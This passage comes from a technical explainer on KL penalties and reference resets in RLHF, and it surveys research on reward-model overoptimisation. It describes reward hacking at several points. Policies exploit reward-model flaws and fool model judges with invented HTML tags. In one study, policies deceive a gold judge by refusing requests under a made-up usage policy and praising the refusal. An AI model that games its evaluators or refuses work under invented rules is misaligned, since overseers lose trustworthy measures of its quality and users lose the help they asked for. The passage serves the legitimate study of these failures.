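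| He and colleagues, DAR | One of two references | Each batch of new responses | GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-5.1 and public benchmarks | Combined effect of two references and a supervised loss |
| Ma and colleagues | The corrected answers, not the model that wrote them | Every response | Four programming benchmarks | Effect of extra supervised examples, with more computation |
| Bai and colleagues | The reference for the proximal term | After a set number of updates | Eight sets of mathematics problems | Effect of a proximal KL term against clipping, with no fixed reference in either |

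## Does staying near the reference protect against errors in the reward?

Resetting the reference lets a policy move further from its starting model, which helps only if the reward is still accurate there. A reward model learns from comparisons of typical responses, often samples from the supervised model that also serves as the reference. If longer answers in that sample were usually better, the reward model may keep preferring longer answers well past the length that people like. Training then raises the proxy reward while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The case for a fixed penalty is that it keeps the policy where the proxy is accurate, which may be worth giving up some reward.

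### A rare response with an inflated reward

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer about 99% of the time, a good answer 1% of the time and, once in a million responses, a string that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, but their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5. The table shows exact re-centred training at β = 0.2.

| Steps | Equivalent fixed penalty | Probability of the exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
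|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.07% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.5% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 15% | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 69% | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 96% | 1.48 | 0.04 |

Each step penalises movement from the previous policy, but nothing limits the total distance, so the exploit eventually takes over. A fixed penalty of 0.04 would lead to the same bad policy. The advantage of a fixed penalty of 0.1 is that training can run for any length of time and the true reward will stay at 0.98, whereas three re-centred steps too many reduce it to 0.04. A developer sees only the proxy reward, which rises throughout. (Real runs don't always follow this pattern, since resets beat every fixed penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tried with Pythia 1B on summarisation.)

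### What Gao and colleagues measured

To make the true reward visible, Gao and colleagues let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled comparisons, from which they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the proxies with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward roughly followed

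R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The gold reward rises, peaks where ln d = a/b − 1, and then falls. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their peak came later and was higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a fixed KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given distance from the initial policy but did not improve the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping early. The exact tabular theory predicts this, because stopping early gives the same policy as a stronger penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that PPO's implicit penalty for moving away from a recent policy seemed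 to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty for moving away from the initial one, but they could not explain why.

The formula also suggests that a moving reference would be safer if developers used k successive reward models, each trained on new comparisons, because each model would have to be accurate over only part of the distance. Assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances d add up, this increases the final gold reward by b d ln k. At the distance where the gold reward would peak with a single reward model, it equals b d, so using four successive models would multiply it by about 2.4. Moving the reference without updating the reward model has no such benefit in this formula.

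### How much distance the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the expected gain over the reference is at most

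s √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit. If p is 1, the logarithm is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. So 500 times as much data supports less than twice the divergence and only 37% more reward.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward grew roughly with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of its variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. These tests selected or reweighted responses sampled from the reference and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several samples, so developers can't simply adopt these KL budgets for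 RLHF. Still, the logarithmic growth suggests that a run whose distance from the original reference grows with every reset can soon exceed the distance its preference data can support.

### When errors are heavy-tailed

A limit on KL divergence may fail to keep the policy away from errors at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay:

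e^(ux) P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every u > 0

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can provably have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If true quality is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, the average quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference's as their KL divergence approaches zero.

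In the proof, responses with errors above some large t have a total probability proportional to 1/t. In the example below, an exploit with error t has probability 10/t, so it adds about 10 to the expected proxy reward in every row. The KL divergence depends on how rare the exploit is under the reference.

| Error t | New probability | KL if the reference probability is 1/t² | KL if the reference probability is e⁻ᵗ |
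|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |

With the heavier tail, the same proxy gain requires less and less divergence. A policy can also use the exploit more often and still stay close to the reference. If the policy produces an error of one million with probability 0.1%, its expected gain is 1,000 and its divergence from the reference is only 0.02 nats. This policy behaves almost exactly like the reference, except for a rare exploit that supplies nearly all its proxy reward.

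The policy that maximises the penalised objective may behave much worse than these low-divergence policies, because other policies can also achieve a high objective. Suppose a single exploit has a reward error of 1,000 and a reference probability of one in a million. The Gibbs policy chooses it more than half the time unless β is above about 72. But at β = 72, a genuine improvement of 1 in the reward raises a response's odds by only 1.4%, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit also prevents almost all useful learning.

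Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality are much less harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, if true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if quality and error are independent standard normal variables under the reference, the Gibbs policy raises average quality by 1/β, so weakening the penalty always helps. The theorem shows that the penalised objective can lead to good policies despite errors, but not that a strong penalty makes them good.

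If errors depend on a response's quality, even light-tailed errors that average zero can mislead training. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the reward model makes large errors only on responses with quality between −1 and 1. Nearly all the highest scores then come from responses in that range. Kwa and colleagues report that the average quality of responses above a score threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, but their point still holds because average quality stops improving.

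### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, though the distribution of Starling's scores for random text was ambiguous.

They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in expected reward while diverging from Llama by 13.35 nats. The exploits in the theorem gain a large reward with little divergence, so this is not one of them. No search can cover all possible sequences, however,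 so such exploits could still exist.

The rewards looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that reward errors depend on quality, for example because text that scores far too highly also has features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

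Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence grows too slowly as a policy moves toward responses that the data barely cover. Their alternative uses the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average probability ratio itself:

C(π) = E[π(y)/π₀(y)], with the expectation over π

The chi-squared divergence, as they define it, is (C − 1)/2. To see why C matters, let Δ(y) be the reward model's error on response y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

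E[|Δ|] under π ≤ √(C(π) × E[Δ²] under π₀)

C therefore limits how much larger the errors can be on the new policy's responses than on the reference's. In the heavy-tailed example above, C stays at about 100 in every row while the KL divergence falls from 0.60 to 0.011, so a chi-squared penalty would detect the exploit that a KL penalty misses.

When the reward is correct, this protection can make the expected reward much lower. Huang and colleagues combine both divergences and show that the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of rewards. Under a KL penalty alone, the factor can be as large as about exp(R/β). In the original example with responses A, B and C, at β = 0.1, the policy under the combined penalty chooses the best response with probability 8% and has an expected reward of 0.25, compared with 94% and 0.97 under the KL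 penalty alone.

Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. To come within ε of the expected reward of a given policy π, it needs about C(π)/ε² comparisons, ignoring factors for the reward range and the size of the policy class. The data need to cover only that policy, whereas the known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. As with the bound on the shortfall, long answers need not make C(π) large. If acceptable answers have a combined probability of 1% under the reference, a policy that samples only from them has C(π) = 100. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, and the best β depends on C(π), which developers don't know.

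### Exploiting a language model as judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. When these smaller judges gave scores without first writing out their reasoning, the policies learned to exploit them, and training scores kept rising while gold scores fell. By default, the team trained its policies without a KL penalty because it had not seen one improve performance.

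Training with judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies with high gold scores, but some of those policies had learned to deceive the gold judge too. These policies refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and then praised the refusal. One policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini-2.0-flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A high gold score is therefore not proof of quality, and the same caution applies to other experiments that use a model in place of people.

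*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that a KL penalty can reduce reward hacking significantly, but that it restricts learning and can worsen the final result. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a policy kept near the reference still maximises the wrong reward, and recommends correcting the reward first.

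### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and try to steer training toward places where its scores are reliable. They maximise

E[proxy reward] − γ ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the model's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A small gradient favours the flat solutions that they credit for the success of resets. Their argument is that reward hacking often finds sharp peaks, where two similar responses get very different scores. If people would rate similar responses similarly, such a gap is probably an error in the proxy.

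One of their bounds quantifies this. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy rewards differ by more than 3. The proxy's average prediction loss on pairs of the policy's responses must then exceed the true reward's by at least 0.22 times the probability of drawing such a pair. The full argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't strictly apply to text. A proxy can also have a flat peak in the wrong place, and this method would not avoid it.

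To apply the penalty, the code computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same sampled responses. It uses the difference between the two gradients to estimate how ‖g‖² changes. In experiments on mathematics, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. The reward-model rows give win rates on AlpacaFarm, and the others give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

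| Source of reward | Model size | No regularisation | Fixed KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

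The fixed penalty helped in every row with a reward model or a judge, and most in the last row. Without regularisation, policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct answer. With reward models, the penalty helped even though all the runs stopped early based on their win rates, which goes beyond what Gao and colleagues found. With rule-based rewards, the penalty lowered accuracy or made almost no difference.

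Gradient regularisation had the highest score in every row of the table, but the models were small. Of these experiments, the team repeated only the 0.5B mathematics runs, with three random seeds, and the 1.5B AlpacaFarm experiment, with three separately trained starting policies and reward models. In the AlpacaFarm repetition with the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation.

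### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

The results with rule-based rewards fit a wider move away from the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, DAPO's developers argued that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. Hu and colleagues showed in 2025 that plain PPO with rule-based rewards can improve reasoning without a KL penalty.

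The main argument for staying close to the reference is weaker when a program computes the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one, because this check is as accurate for unusual responses as for typical ones. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 also rules out the heavy-tailed exploit. With such rewards, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference can gain at most √(K/2) in average reward over it, which is 0.2 when K is 0.08.

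Long reasoning also increases the penalty. If a policy diverges from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the divergence adds up to 100 nats over a 10,000-token response. At β = 0.01, the penalty would cancel the entire reward of 1 for a correct answer.

A checker can still accept hacks along with genuine solutions, which is the case *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies. In one experiment, a policy with parameters shared across prompts saw its share of hacks rise from 5% to 100% and its accuracy fall from 92.6% to zero. When the policy had separate parameters for each prompt, the share of hacks stayed below its initial level.

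A fixed penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference's mixture of genuine solutions and hacks, as the Gibbs formula predicts for responses with equal rewards. That would help in a case like this one. But in another setting, sharing parameters had reduced the hacks, and raising β to 0.3 undid the improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. So the penalty helps only if the reference's mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

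### Forgetting

Another reason to stay near the reference is to preserve skills that the reward doesn't measure. But the KL penalty covers only the prompts used in training. Suppose one parameter θ determines the log-odds of a correct answer, which are θ on a mathematics prompt and 3 − 4θ on a history question. If training uses only the mathematics prompt and raises θ from 0 to 1, accuracy in mathematics rises from 50% to 73% with a divergence of 0.11 nats. Accuracy on the history question falls from 95% to 27%, but the penalty doesn't include this change. A moving reference has the same limitation and allows θ to move further from its initial value.

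InstructGPT did worse on some benchmarks despite a fixed KL penalty, which fits this explanation. In response, OpenAI added pretraining text, which covers material that the RLHF prompts leave out.

A policy can also get worse at part of the task it is being trained on. Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy on the MATH dataset with rule-based rewards and no regularisation. Its accuracy on the hardest group of problems rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest group kept improving, from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group reached 16.2%. The policy without regularisation still did better on hard problems than the initial model, so it had lost only part of what it gained in training.
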